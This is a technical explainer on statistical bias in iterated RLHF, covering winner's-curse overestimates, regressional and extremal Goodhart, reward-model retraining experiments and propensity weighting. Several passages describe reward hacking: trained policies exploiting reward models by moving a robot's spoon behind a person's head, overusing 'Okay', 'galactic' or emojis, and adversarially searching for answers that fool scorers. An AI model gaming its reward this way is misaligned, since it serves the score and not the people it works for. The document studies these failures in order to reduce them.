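The policy first writes A, and a fresh label lowers A's score to 2.0. C now has the highest score, so the policy writes C, and a fresh label lowers C's score to 1.8. A then has the highest score again. Further labels would bring A's score down towards 1.0 and C's towards 1.2, but C's would never fall below B's score of 1.0, so the policy never returns to B, the best answer. With noisier labels, a run of low ones could eventually push both A's and C's scores below B's, and the policy would then write B again.

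Real labels are comparisons, which makes inflated scores harder to correct. Comparing A with another answer whose score is also 2.0 too high reveals no error, as with two bulleted lists. The developer would have to compare one of them with an answer whose score is not inflated, perhaps one from an earlier policy. But because the reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, correcting A's score can also correct the scores of similar answers.

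### Why choosing again brings new overestimates

The table also shows that correcting one overestimate can expose another. C's score was always 1.2 too high, but this mattered only once A's score had dropped below C's.

In the example with 16 answers, the top answer's score averages 1.87 after relabelling, and the second-highest score averages 1.82. In nearly half of all cases, the top answer drops below the runner-up, which has not been relabelled. If the policy then switches to whichever answer scores highest, that answer's score averages about 2.15 and its quality about 1.28. The overestimate is about 0.87, compared with 0.62 if the policy had kept its first choice. The policy gains very little from the switch because it compares a score based on two labels with one based on a single label and ignores the difference in reliability.

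Relabelling all 16 answers would work better. Each score would then be the average of two labels, with an error variance of 0.5, and the top answer would have an expected quality of 1.44. Its score would still be 0.72 too high on average. More data makes the errors smaller, but after each refit the policy still favours answers with positive errors.

Hu and Tang measured this effect in systems that improve their own instructions. In each generation, a language model writes four new versions of its current instruction, scores them on a small set of test questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current version. These systems use no reward model, but they also choose the option with the highest score. In runs that reused the same 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

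Reusing the questions also causes lock-in, where an instruction that won by luck keeps its inflated score and any replacement has to beat that score. Iterated RLHF is less exposed to this because developers collect new labels, but if they pool these with the old ones, the lucky labels stay in the dataset. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

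Reducing the overestimates did not reliably lead to better instructions. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for adopting a new version, including choosing the winner on half the questions and confirming it on the other half. Over whole runs, none of the rules beat adopting the version with the highest score. In an exploratory test with three runs, drawing new questions in each generation did not raise the final gain either.

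### Errors on answers unlike any in the data

So far the errors have been random, and a reward model fitted to another sample would make different ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call the resulting shortfall regressional Goodhart. The name combines regression to the mean with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For normally distributed quality and error, both with mean zero, their formula is

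expected quality, given the score = score × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σₑ²)

With equal variances, the formula gives the one half used above. It also implies that expected quality always rises with the score. Random error of this kind therefore makes true quality rise more slowly than the score, but it can't explain why true quality falls as training continues. Gao and colleagues observed such falls, so they concluded that their reward models had either errors with a different distribution or another kind of fault.

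The main suspected cause was extremal Goodhart, in which the policy starts producing answers unlike any in the training data and the reward model scores them wrongly. The earlier reward model that could reward only length had this fault, and more comparisons of the same kind of answers could not fix it.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the outcomes have no random error. The best treatment level is somewhere between 0 and 1, but the fitted model has the wrong form and recommends 1. If the best level is 0.5, the model predicts that its recommendation will achieve 75% of the best possible outcome, when the true outcome is zero. This can happen even if the data come from randomly assigned treatments, the model is accurate on those data, and the analyst evaluates the recommendation on a separate half of the sample. Splitting the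 sample helps guard against chance errors, but both halves contain the same mix of treatments and lead to the same wrong model. To discover the mistake, someone has to try the recommended treatment and record the outcome.

In iterated RLHF, raters judge the new policy's answers, and their comparisons can correct errors in the reward model's scores. A systematic error, such as overrating very long answers, is easier to correct than many separate random ones, because a moderate number of comparisons showing that these answers are bad can lower the scores of all of them.

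### The prediction for iterated RLHF

Gao and colleagues turned this reasoning into a prediction. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a gold reward model of 6 billion. They then optimised policies against the fitted scores and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They link the two coefficients to the two kinds of error. The score of the fitted reward model grows roughly in proportion to d, and α falls short of its slope by an amount they attribute to regressional error. The β term makes the gold score eventually fall, and they attribute it mostly to extremal error.

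If a developer covers the same total distance in k rounds, refitting the reward model each time, each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score by weakening the term linked to extremal error, and it leaves the α term unchanged. In a post about the paper, its first author, writing as leogao, predicted that iterated RLHF would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

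The derivation makes the strong assumptions that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula implies that every round can gain as much as the first, so the highest achievable gold score with k rounds is k times that with one. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail at very short distances, so they say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. They also say that further research should test the assumptions.

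The assumption about α also implies that regressional error won't shrink. This is reasonable if each reward model is trained on a new batch of the same size and is as noisy as the one before. It is less reasonable if developers pool their batches, because random error should then decrease. In the 16-answer example, a second label for every answer cut the overestimate from 1.25 to 0.72. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores, though the coefficients did not follow a clear pattern as the data grew.

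A reader of the post doubted that the effects of the two kinds of error separate so neatly. Gao replied that one subset of regressional error, in which the score is the gold score plus well-behaved noise, can be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". For example, when a reward model has seen only a few very long answers, its scores for them are wrong partly because of chance in those comparisons and partly because it extrapolates from shorter answers.

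The closest test so far comes from Wolf and colleagues, who found that the gap between fitted and gold scores narrowed over four rounds but did not close. This is consistent with the prediction but does not confirm it. In their most successful set-up, each round pooled all earlier comparisons, which should reduce random error, and included answers from the latest policy, which should reduce extremal error. The policy also restarted from the same point in every round, so its distances did not add up as the formula requires. Gains diminished in later rounds, which is evidence against constant coefficients, at least under these conditions.

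An experiment could separate random from systematic error by giving one group of reward models repeated, noisy labels on old answers and another group the same total number of labels on new answers. Bai and colleagues' method of fitting two reward models to separate halves of the data would also help. If only the reward model used to train the policy gives an answer a high score, luck in that model's half of the data is a likely cause. A systematic error is more likely if both models overrate the same answers.

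### Labelling only the best and the worst

Which answers are compared determines which errors new labels can correct. In the recipe of Dong and colleagues, the policy writes several answers to each prompt (the paper mentions both 8 and 16), half of them with more randomness. A reward model ranks them, and only the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers form a training pair. This is meant to make the two answers as different as possible, so that the policy learns more from each pair.

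Suppose first that people label these pairs. With 16 answers, the predicted difference between the best and the worst averages 2.50 − (−2.50) = 5.00, but the expected true difference is only 2.50. If these numbers are Bradley–Terry scores, the predicted difference means the lower-scored answer should win about once in 150 comparisons, while a true difference of 2.5 means it wins about once in 13. Training the reward model on enough of these comparisons would reduce the exaggerated difference, correcting the overestimate at the top and the underestimate at the bottom together.

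This does little to solve the problem of abandoned answers, because good answers with unlucky scores are mostly among the fourteen that get no label. An answer with a quality of 2 and an error of −2 has a score of 0, in the middle of the ranking. It would need an error of about −4.5 to reach the average score of the lowest-scoring answer. The answers at the bottom are mostly bad ones that the reward model rates as even worse, so correcting their scores rarely changes which answer the policy should write.

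Comparing the top-ranked answer with the bottom-ranked one also gives little evidence about whether the top answer should rank above those just below it. The top two answers have expected qualities of 1.25 and about 0.91, so they could easily be ranked in the wrong order, and comparing them directly would be more useful for catching that mistake. A developer could send raters some pairs from the top of the ranking and some that include a randomly chosen answer, so that raters might also see middle-ranked answers that were scored too low by chance.

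Because human feedback was too expensive, Dong and colleagues took these labels from the same reward model that ranked the answers, so the highest-scoring answer was always labelled as the better one. The model had been trained on public preference datasets before the loop began and stayed fixed during the three rounds, so the new pairs contained no independent evidence about its mistakes. An answer that ranked first because of an error became a training example of a good answer, and its expected overestimate stayed at 1.25 however many rounds followed.

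The recipe still improved the policy. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers and adjusts for length, the win rate was 31.3% after iterative training, compared with 22.5% for a version trained on preference data collected in advance. A policy can still learn from a fixed reward model's scores for its new answers, and Dong and colleagues suggest that reward models usually generalise better than policies do. But their reward model slightly favoured longer answers, and the trained policy's answers became much longer. There was no rater to correct this during training, so they tested a version that subtracted a length penalty from the score.

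## What experiments with repeated retraining have measured

The arguments so far conflict. Several groups have run the retraining loop for more than one round, but nearly all of them measured how good the policy became, which is easier to measure than the errors in the reward estimates.

### Four rounds with a known judge

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter language model from the open Pythia family. In each of four rounds, it answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for RLHF methods. Their gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair, a reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters was trained on those choices, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 new instructions. Each set-up ran with eight random seeds, except one, which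 had four because computing power was limited.

In the first round, the gold score eventually collapsed, falling below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence measured with natural logarithms. The figure that Dong and colleagues took from Anthropic's training curves comes to about 25 nats.) By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original one no longer collapsed in this way. The gap between fitted and gold scores narrowed but did not close. Most set-ups gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation.

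Much of this benefit appeared at distances that Anthropic's policies may never have reached. The comparison is rough, because longer answers produce larger divergences, but a developer who stops at 25 nats should not expect retraining to help as much as it did at 200 nats.

Two reward models can agree on average and still disagree about the highest-scoring answers, which matter most for training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores. They rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If g and g′ are the gold scores of two randomly drawn answers, and r and r′ are scores from the fitted model,

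MMD² = E[k(g, g′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(g, r)]

where k measures similarity. It is 1 for two identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

In every round, the MMD rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round. This is consistent with how the data are collected. Each policy restarts from the original one and first moves towards the kind of answers its predecessor wrote, for which the reward model has comparisons, and then moves beyond them.

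However, the MMD is a weak test of whether individual scores are right. Suppose three answers have gold scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the fitted model gives them 1, 0 and −1. The MMD is zero because the distributions are identical, yet the model ranks the answers backwards. Rescaling also hides the error when a model overrates every answer by the same amount. When the reward model learned only from the latest batch, the MMD stayed low throughout the final round, although pooling all the batches produced better policies.

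None of these measurements estimates bias as statisticians define it. The gap between fitted and gold scores is measured on the answers the policy is currently writing, so it combines the effects of adaptive sampling, choosing high scores, limited capacity and too little data. To isolate the bias from adaptive sampling, an experimenter would fix a set of answer pairs in advance, repeat all four rounds many times, and compare the average fitted difference for each pair with the gold difference. A control group would use the same number of comparisons on answers from policies fixed beforehand. A run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, so a hundred repetitions of one set-up would take about 3,500 hours, which a well-funded laboratory could manage.

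The experiment doesn't measure coverage either, because the reward models produced no intervals. Even with intervals, eight runs would be too few. If a method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that the intervals for a given pair contained it in all eight runs.

### More comparisons or better ones

Pooling the batches worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and its advantage was already visible in the second round. But pooling also means more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the one fitted to the latest batch had 1,000.

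The constant-size sample helps to separate the two explanations because it also contained 1,000 comparisons, but they were drawn equally from all the batches so far. Policies trained this way did slightly better than those trained on the latest batch alone, and worse than those trained on everything. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore came from the number of comparisons, and little from mixing old and new ones. The small advantage of mixing is uncertain, because the latest-batch condition had only four seeds. Wolf and colleagues also tried a sample in which each instruction appeared exactly once, but this made only a modest difference.

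The source of the answers still matters. The latest-batch reward model in round four and the reward model in round one each learned from 1,000 comparisons, and their policies started from the same point. Only the policy in round one collapsed, so the same number of comparisons was more useful when the answers came from a trained policy. Those comparisons also cost more, because the developer had to buy three earlier batches to produce that policy. To find out whether the extra cost was worthwhile, we would need a fifth condition with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers.

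In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared two policies of 52 billion parameters, trained with identical settings on helpfulness alone. One used a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage of data collection. The other used one fitted to the same number, split evenly between first-stage comparisons, comparisons of answers selected by a reward model, and comparisons from retrained policies. People preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. The team's iterated policies had already looked better than its earlier ones, but they had also had about 20% more data and improved training settings, differences that this experiment removed.

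Replacing two thirds of the original data with adaptively chosen data therefore improved results, at least in the one reported pair of runs. This is good evidence that adaptive collection should not be avoided altogether. It is weaker evidence about labeling cost, because the policies that wrote the newer answers had already learned from earlier comparisons, so the mixture benefited indirectly from labels it did not contain.

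Asghari and colleagues count every label from the start, which avoids this problem. Their policy has 9 billion parameters, and their simulated judge is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. All the repeated schedules described earlier did much better on 1,000 new prompts than collecting the data in advance. The fastest schedule, combined with selecting pairs by disagreement, did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the performance reached with 200,000 collected in advance.

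Overtraining in the baseline can't easily explain the difference, because the comparison used the best saved version of the policy trained on data collected in advance. But the tenfold figure reflects several changes together. The winning system also had a different scoring layer and a modified policy update, and it chose which pairs the judge saw. The projection that it would need a thousandth of the labels at larger scale comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

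*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also mixes old and new data, but without new human labels. It trains the policy and the reward model in turn over two rounds. Some of the reward model's new training pairs treat the updated policy's answers as better than its predecessor's, and the reward model itself labels the others. A mixture of the two kinds worked better than either alone. The proposed explanation is that the self-labelled pairs keep the reward model from forgetting its original preferences, while the comparisons between policies teach it about better answers. This can work only if the updated policy really is better. If it has learned to exploit the reward model, the comparisons between policies will reinforce the mistake.

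Pooling has drawbacks that these experiments don't measure separately. It keeps old labels that were too high by chance, and it weights each policy's answers by the size of its batch, whether or not those answers still matter. Ackermann and colleagues propose changing the weights, which requires no new labels.

### Where the next policy starts

A developer who has retrained the reward model must also decide which policy to train against it. Wolf and colleagues compared three options. The new policy could start again from the original one, continue from the last trained policy, or start from a point between the two latest policies' positions. In the last case, each parameter of the new starting point is

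(1 − η) × its value at the last starting point + η × its value after the last round of training

where η is between 0 and 1. Setting η to 1 means simply continuing from the last policy.

Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous one overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then their answers had become much less varied, which left further training little to work with. Interpolation improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover. It did better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might catch up with more rounds of training.

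Correcting the reward model may not be enough to correct the policy, because reinforcement learning can reward only answers the policy writes, and the policy may have almost stopped writing ordinary ones. Bai and colleagues also worried about losing variety, and collected comparisons from several saved versions of their policies at once.

Combining the reward models instead of the data gave less benefit. The experiments tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest of their scores, and averaging their parameters. With the smaller reward models, averaging either scores or parameters did about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did substantially better, and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Results from a 70-million-parameter model are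 therefore a poor guide to which method a large laboratory should choose.

The experiment by Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, shows how badly continued training can go. They worked with simulated robots, so each answer in a comparison was a sequence of movements instead of a text. A known reward function supplied the preferences. They first fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons collected in advance and trained a policy against it, with these results:

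| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. The reward model scored the robot's policy more than twice as high as a policy trained on the true reward.

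Tien and colleagues then tried collecting data over 50 rounds. After each round, they took 10 movement sequences from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original sequences, and added the results to the training data. Test error stayed very low, but the policy's true reward and success rate remained poor.

The failure is surprising because comparing a spoon behind the head with a spoon at the mouth should reveal the mistake. It may be partly because the experiment kept adjusting the same reward model and policy instead of restarting them, the approach that failed for Wolf and colleagues. Each round also added only ten new behaviours, however many pairs they formed, which may also have contributed. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and don't separate these explanations. It therefore shows that 50 rounds can fail, but not that the new comparisons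 were useless.

There is also evidence that a policy can do well without restarting. In the fastest schedule of Asghari and colleagues, both the reward model and the policy continue from where they were. Earlier versions of this method improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Going back to a saved policy or slowing down the learning helped, but lowered performance. Their own solution was to change the signal that tells the policy how strongly to favour answer Y over Y′:

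signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

Without the small positive number ε, the signals for the two answers in a pair add up to zero, so the policy learns to favour one as much as it learns to avoid the other. With ε, it gets a slight push towards both of the answers it has just written. Adding ε prevented the deterioration without changing the labels or how the reward model learned from them. Errors in the reward model therefore can't have been the whole cause, and a falling win rate in a repeated-training experiment doesn't by itself prove that the scores are biased.

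Wolf and colleagues relate whether the loop settles to performative prediction, a theory of models that change their own future data. In this theory, a reward model is stable if training a policy against it, collecting comparisons on that policy's answers and refitting produces the same reward model. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to approach a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks the second condition, because a small change in the reward model can reverse the ranking of two answers with nearly equal scores.

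The earlier reward model that could reward only length swung back and forth when fitted to the latest batch alone. Pooling all the batches dampens such swings, because the tenth batch is then only a tenth of the data. For the same reason, a model fitted to the pooled data takes longer to correct a mistake that the first nine batches share.

### Fifteen versions with human judges

Experiments with a gold model leave out much of what changes in practice, including the users, the prompts and the raters. Meta's social chatbots went through more rounds than any of the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, and used human annotators throughout. Nie and colleagues report how well four successive reward models predicted annotators' choices in four batches of comparisons. Each model was fitted to all the comparisons available by a given date in 2024. The table covers fixed conversations. Bold figures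 are for the newest batch in each model's training data, and figures to their right are for later batches.

| Data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | **72.5%** | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | **72.1%** | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | **72.5%** | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | **74.2%** |

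Each reward model did only a little better than guessing on the next batch, and adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy on it to about 72% to 74%. The pattern was similar in live conversations with annotators, but accuracy was lower, at 50% to 55% on the next batch and 63% to 67% once that batch was in the training data.

The figures for later batches matter more for policy training, because a policy trained against the October model will write answers that resemble the next batch more than the last one. Yet seven of the eight versions Meta released publicly increased user engagement in week-long randomised tests. A reward model can be wrong about many individual pairs and still improve the policy on average.

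Accuracy on old batches hardly changed as new ones arrived. The absence of a large drop is mild evidence against the kind of rigid, misspecified reward model discussed earlier. Nie and colleagues take the lack of much improvement to suggest that each batch contained somewhat different preferences. They credit their consistent instructions to annotators for the lack of conflict between batches.

It's less clear that retraining on the policy's own answers caused the drop on each new batch. If preferences or answers had drifted gradually, the October model should have beaten the September model on the December batch, but it was slightly worse. Prompts, candidate answers and annotators may all have changed between batches, and their effects can't be separated using the table.

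Retraining did not prevent overoptimisation. Version 12 came after many rounds of new data. On prompts from user traffic, a reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. When users tried version 12, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9% and its breadth barely changed. The model had also started using far more emojis.

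Nie and colleagues responded by limiting how much each version could change. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a large difference between the two kinds of prompt, as a warning. The limit is based largely on one failure. The next three versions did better, but the team had also changed the annotators' instructions and the training data to discourage emojis, so the limit can't explain all of the improvement.

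Engagement also differs from what the annotators judged, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly could still produce a chatbot that users left sooner. The gold-model experiments rule out this mismatch by using the same judge for training and evaluation, so a fall in gold score is more direct evidence of statistical error than a fall in engagement.

Meta's team also tested whether old prompts are good enough for training the policy. Starting from the same model, they trained one version on prompts from the latest model's conversations and another on prompts from earlier models' conversations. Training on the latest prompts led to 10.6% deeper engagement. This experiment isolated the effect of the prompts' source, which the comparison of reward models across batches could not do.

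### Retraining on the faults already found

A developer can look for answers that fool the reward model and train on those instead of on ordinary comparisons of the new policy's answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) automate the search by training a separate policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores poorly. They keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, pair each with an ordinary answer, and label the ordinary one as better. They then add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and fit a new reward model from scratch.

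Before any retraining, in a test with a gold reward model, the search produced an answer for each of the 128 test prompts that the target model rated above average and the gold model rated among the worst. A policy that had trained for too long produced such an answer for only 1.3% of the prompts. After two rounds of adding pairs and refitting, the search no longer succeeded, and policies could train for about three times as many steps before they began to exploit the reward model.

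Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had less success. They trained a counselling chatbot against a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences, and measured its quality with MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations. As the reward score kept rising, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

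A language model read sampled replies during training and listed the habits the reward model seemed to encourage. Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on these habits. Its test accuracy remained similar, and a new policy exploited it again, mostly through different habits. Similarly, in the earlier example with three answers, correcting the score of one overrated answer led the policy to another.

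Checking for new habits throughout training worked better. Every five training steps, the language model proposed a penalty for any new habit, and the system subtracted 0.5 from a reply's score for each penalty that applied. The benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84, and the penalties still helped with the retrained reward model. Because new penalties are added within a few steps, a habit has less time to spread through the policy's answers than it would between two rounds of human comparisons.

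The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bukharin and colleagues stopped when their search found no more faults, but a policy trained for three times as long may still find others. The search also depends on two reward models disagreeing. If both learned from the same raters to favor long or flattering answers, they will agree on those answers and the search will miss them.

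## Weighting comparisons by the probability that they were collected

Pooled comparisons can have different weights. The standard statistical method for setting them is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each comparison in proportion to one over its propensity, the probability that it was collected.

### Why dividing by the propensity removes the bias

Suppose that in each round a rule looks at all the earlier results and then draws arm 1 with probability e. If it does, the round's score is the result divided by e. If it draws another arm, the score is 0. Let μ be arm 1's true mean. Given everything that happened earlier, the expected score is

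e × (μ / e) + (1 − e) × 0 = μ

Every round's score is right on average, and so is the average of the scores over a number of rounds fixed in advance.

The proof holds however strongly e depends on past results. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* that the important difference from the plain average is the denominator. The weighted estimate divides by the number of rounds, which is fixed, whereas the plain average divides by the arm's number of draws, which depends on luck. The developer has to know e, and e must always be above zero, because an arm that the rule never draws gets an estimate of 0 whatever its true mean.

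The greedy rule in the earlier three-draw example breaks that condition, so no weights can correct its estimates. Suppose instead that the third draw goes to the leader with probability 0.9 and to the other arm with probability 0.1. Arm 1 again counts as the leader in a tie. If both true means are 0.5, arm 1's plain average has a mean of 0.45 over many runs. The weighted estimate, which averages arm 1's first result with its score from the third round, has a mean of exactly 0.5. It leaves out the second round because that draw always goes to arm 2.

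But the mean squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.42. In about one run in 80, arm 1 starts behind, gets the third draw anyway and returns a yes. Its score for that round is 1/0.1 = 10, and the estimate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds prevents such absurd values. The estimate of 5 becomes 10/11, or 0.91. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes estimators of this kind, which have less variance but some bias in small samples. In this example nearly all of the bias returns, since the estimate again averages about 0.45.

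### Adding a prediction and correcting its error

The augmented form of the estimator starts from a prediction m, made using only earlier results. The score for a round is

m + (result − m) / e if the rule draws arm 1, and m if it does not

The expected score is m + e × (μ − m)/e, which is again μ. The prediction m cancels, so even a bad one doesn't change the expected score. Hadad and colleagues note that the prediction can even be inconsistent. A good prediction reduces the variance, because dividing by e now magnifies only the prediction's error, not the whole result.

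In the three-draw example, predicting 0.5 in the third round lowers the mean squared error from 0.42 to 0.27, but the plain average still does better, at 0.16. With only three draws, removing a bias of 0.05 adds more error through variance than the bias itself causes. Weighting compares better in long experiments if the weights stay moderate, because the variance falls as rounds accumulate, while the bias of a plain average may persist.

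Statisticians call an estimator like this doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. According to the survey, combining the two is appealing because predictions alone have the model's bias and weights alone have high variance. In iterated RLHF, a developer would use a reward model for the predictions and fresh human choices for the corrections.

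### How small propensities inflate the variance

Li and Zhao derive the exact variance of the weighted estimate for a fixed group of T people:

variance = (1/T²) × Σ (E[1/eₜ] − 1) Yₜ²

where Yₜ is the result that person t would give and eₜ is the probability of observing it. Suppose there are 1,000 raters, of whom 500 would approve of an answer, and the system shows it to each rater with the same probability. The last column of the table adds predictions of 0.9 for the raters who would approve and 0.1 for those who would not. Standard errors are in percentage points.

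| Propensity | Weight | Expected number of raters who see the answer | Standard error, weights only | Standard error, weights and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 500 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 22.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 70.7 | 10.0 |

With a propensity of 0.001 and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is larger than the true rate. The estimate is usually 0%, but sometimes it is 100% or 200%.

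A few very low propensities can dominate the formula because it contains the average of 1/e. If e is 0.5 in nine rounds out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth, the average of 1/e is about 102, nearly the same as for a constant propensity of 0.01. Checking only the average propensity, which is 0.45, would not reveal the problem.

A minimum sampling probability limits how large the weights can get. If every arm always has at least a 5% chance of being sampled, no weight exceeds 20. The ε-greedy rule provides such a floor automatically. The developer has to set the floor before collection begins.

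### The same data need different weights for different targets

Weighting by 1/e treats every member of a fixed population equally. Li and Zhao take the people in the experiment as that population. A developer training a policy usually has another target, the answers the current policy would write. The general weight covers both:

weight = probability under the target / probability under the collection rule

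Suppose an old policy wrote bulleted lists 80% of the time and prose the other 20%, and raters compared 100 of its answers with a standard answer. Lists won 40% of their comparisons and prose won 70%. The next table gives the estimated win rate for three targets. The last column is a rough equivalent sample size, calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

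| Target | Weight for a list | Weight for prose | Estimated win rate | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old policy's answers | 1 | 1 | 46% | 100 |
| A fixed set, half lists and half prose | 0.625 | 2.5 | 55% | 64 |
| A current policy that writes 5% lists | 0.0625 | 4.75 | 68.5% | 22 |

Each of the three estimates is correct for its own target. The fixed set suits a developer who wants to compare this month's reward model with last month's, because both are measured against the same standard. The current policy's answers are the better target for the next training update, but the old data contain less information about them.

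To fit a reward model, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight. In large samples, the choice of weights matters only if the reward model is misspecified. In the earlier example of a reward model that could reward only length, suppose 90% of the comparisons are between lengths 0 and 1 and 10% are between lengths 1 and 2. The fitted slope is +0.78. If the current policy would produce the two kinds of pair in the opposite proportions, the weights are 1/9 and 9. The same labels then give a slope of −0.78, so training on this reward would push the policy to write less instead of more.

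Under the general formula, drawing a share s of the comparisons at random from the target distribution keeps every weight at or below 1/s, because each pair's collection probability is then at least s times its target probability. A 10% share limits every weight to 10, even when there are far too many possible pairs to give each one a useful minimum probability of being collected.

Suppose a system draws sixteen answers, which form 120 possible pairs. It sends out the pair on which its scoring networks disagree most 90% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the 120 pairs at random. For a target in which all pairs are equally likely, the pair with the most disagreement gets a weight of about 0.009 and any other pair gets 10. By the measure in the table, 20,000 such comparisons are worth about 2,000 random ones, which is roughly the number the system picked at random. The developer could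 analyse only those, with equal weights, and lose almost nothing. Weighting helps more when the rule spreads its choices widely enough to overlap with the target.

### What a developer has to record

For language models, the propensity of a comparison has several factors, one of which is the probability of choosing the prompt. A system that favours difficult prompts, as Meta's did, has to record how strongly it favoured each one.

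Another factor is the probability of each answer under the settings used to generate it. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Ackermann and colleagues, for example, generated the answers for their comparisons at a temperature of 1.0 and the answers for policy training at 0.7, so the same model gives the same answer a different probability at each temperature.

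The remaining factor is the probability of pairing those two answers and sending them to a rater. If the system picks a pair at random from sixteen answers, this probability is 1/120. If it uses a more elaborate rule, it has to calculate the probability when it picks the pair, while the discarded answers are still available.

Ordinary preference datasets don't record the probability that each comparison was collected. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses the uncertainty of reward estimates to guide data collection, describes the usual dataset as prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A developer who has kept every old policy can recompute the answers' probabilities later, but not the probability that the system paired two answers if that depended on fourteen answers it has since deleted.

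Deterministic selection is a worse problem than a missing record. Given sixteen answers, a rule that always sends out the pair with the most disagreement gives that pair a propensity of 1 and the other 119 a propensity of 0. The earlier pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would almost never reach a rater. Averaging over all the sets of sixteen answers that the policy might have written would give the pair a tiny chance of selection, but the calculation is impractical and the resulting weight would be enormous.

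Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that when part of the target is unreachable, a weighted average sums over the reachable part and counts the rest as zero. If 40% of the target consists of pairs that the rule never picks, the estimate rests on the other 60%, and the gap can't be detected from the data. Replacing a small share of the deterministic choices with random ones fixes this with little downside.

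Weighting by the correct propensities doesn't correct the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers choices that shift with the rater's state at the time. If the shift changes the fitted reward difference between two answers by Δr, the relative odds that an ideally trained policy writes them change by a factor of exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With λ = 0.05 and Δr = 0.1, the factor is 7.4. It is therefore also worth recording who made each judgement and when.

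### The weight for a pair of answers

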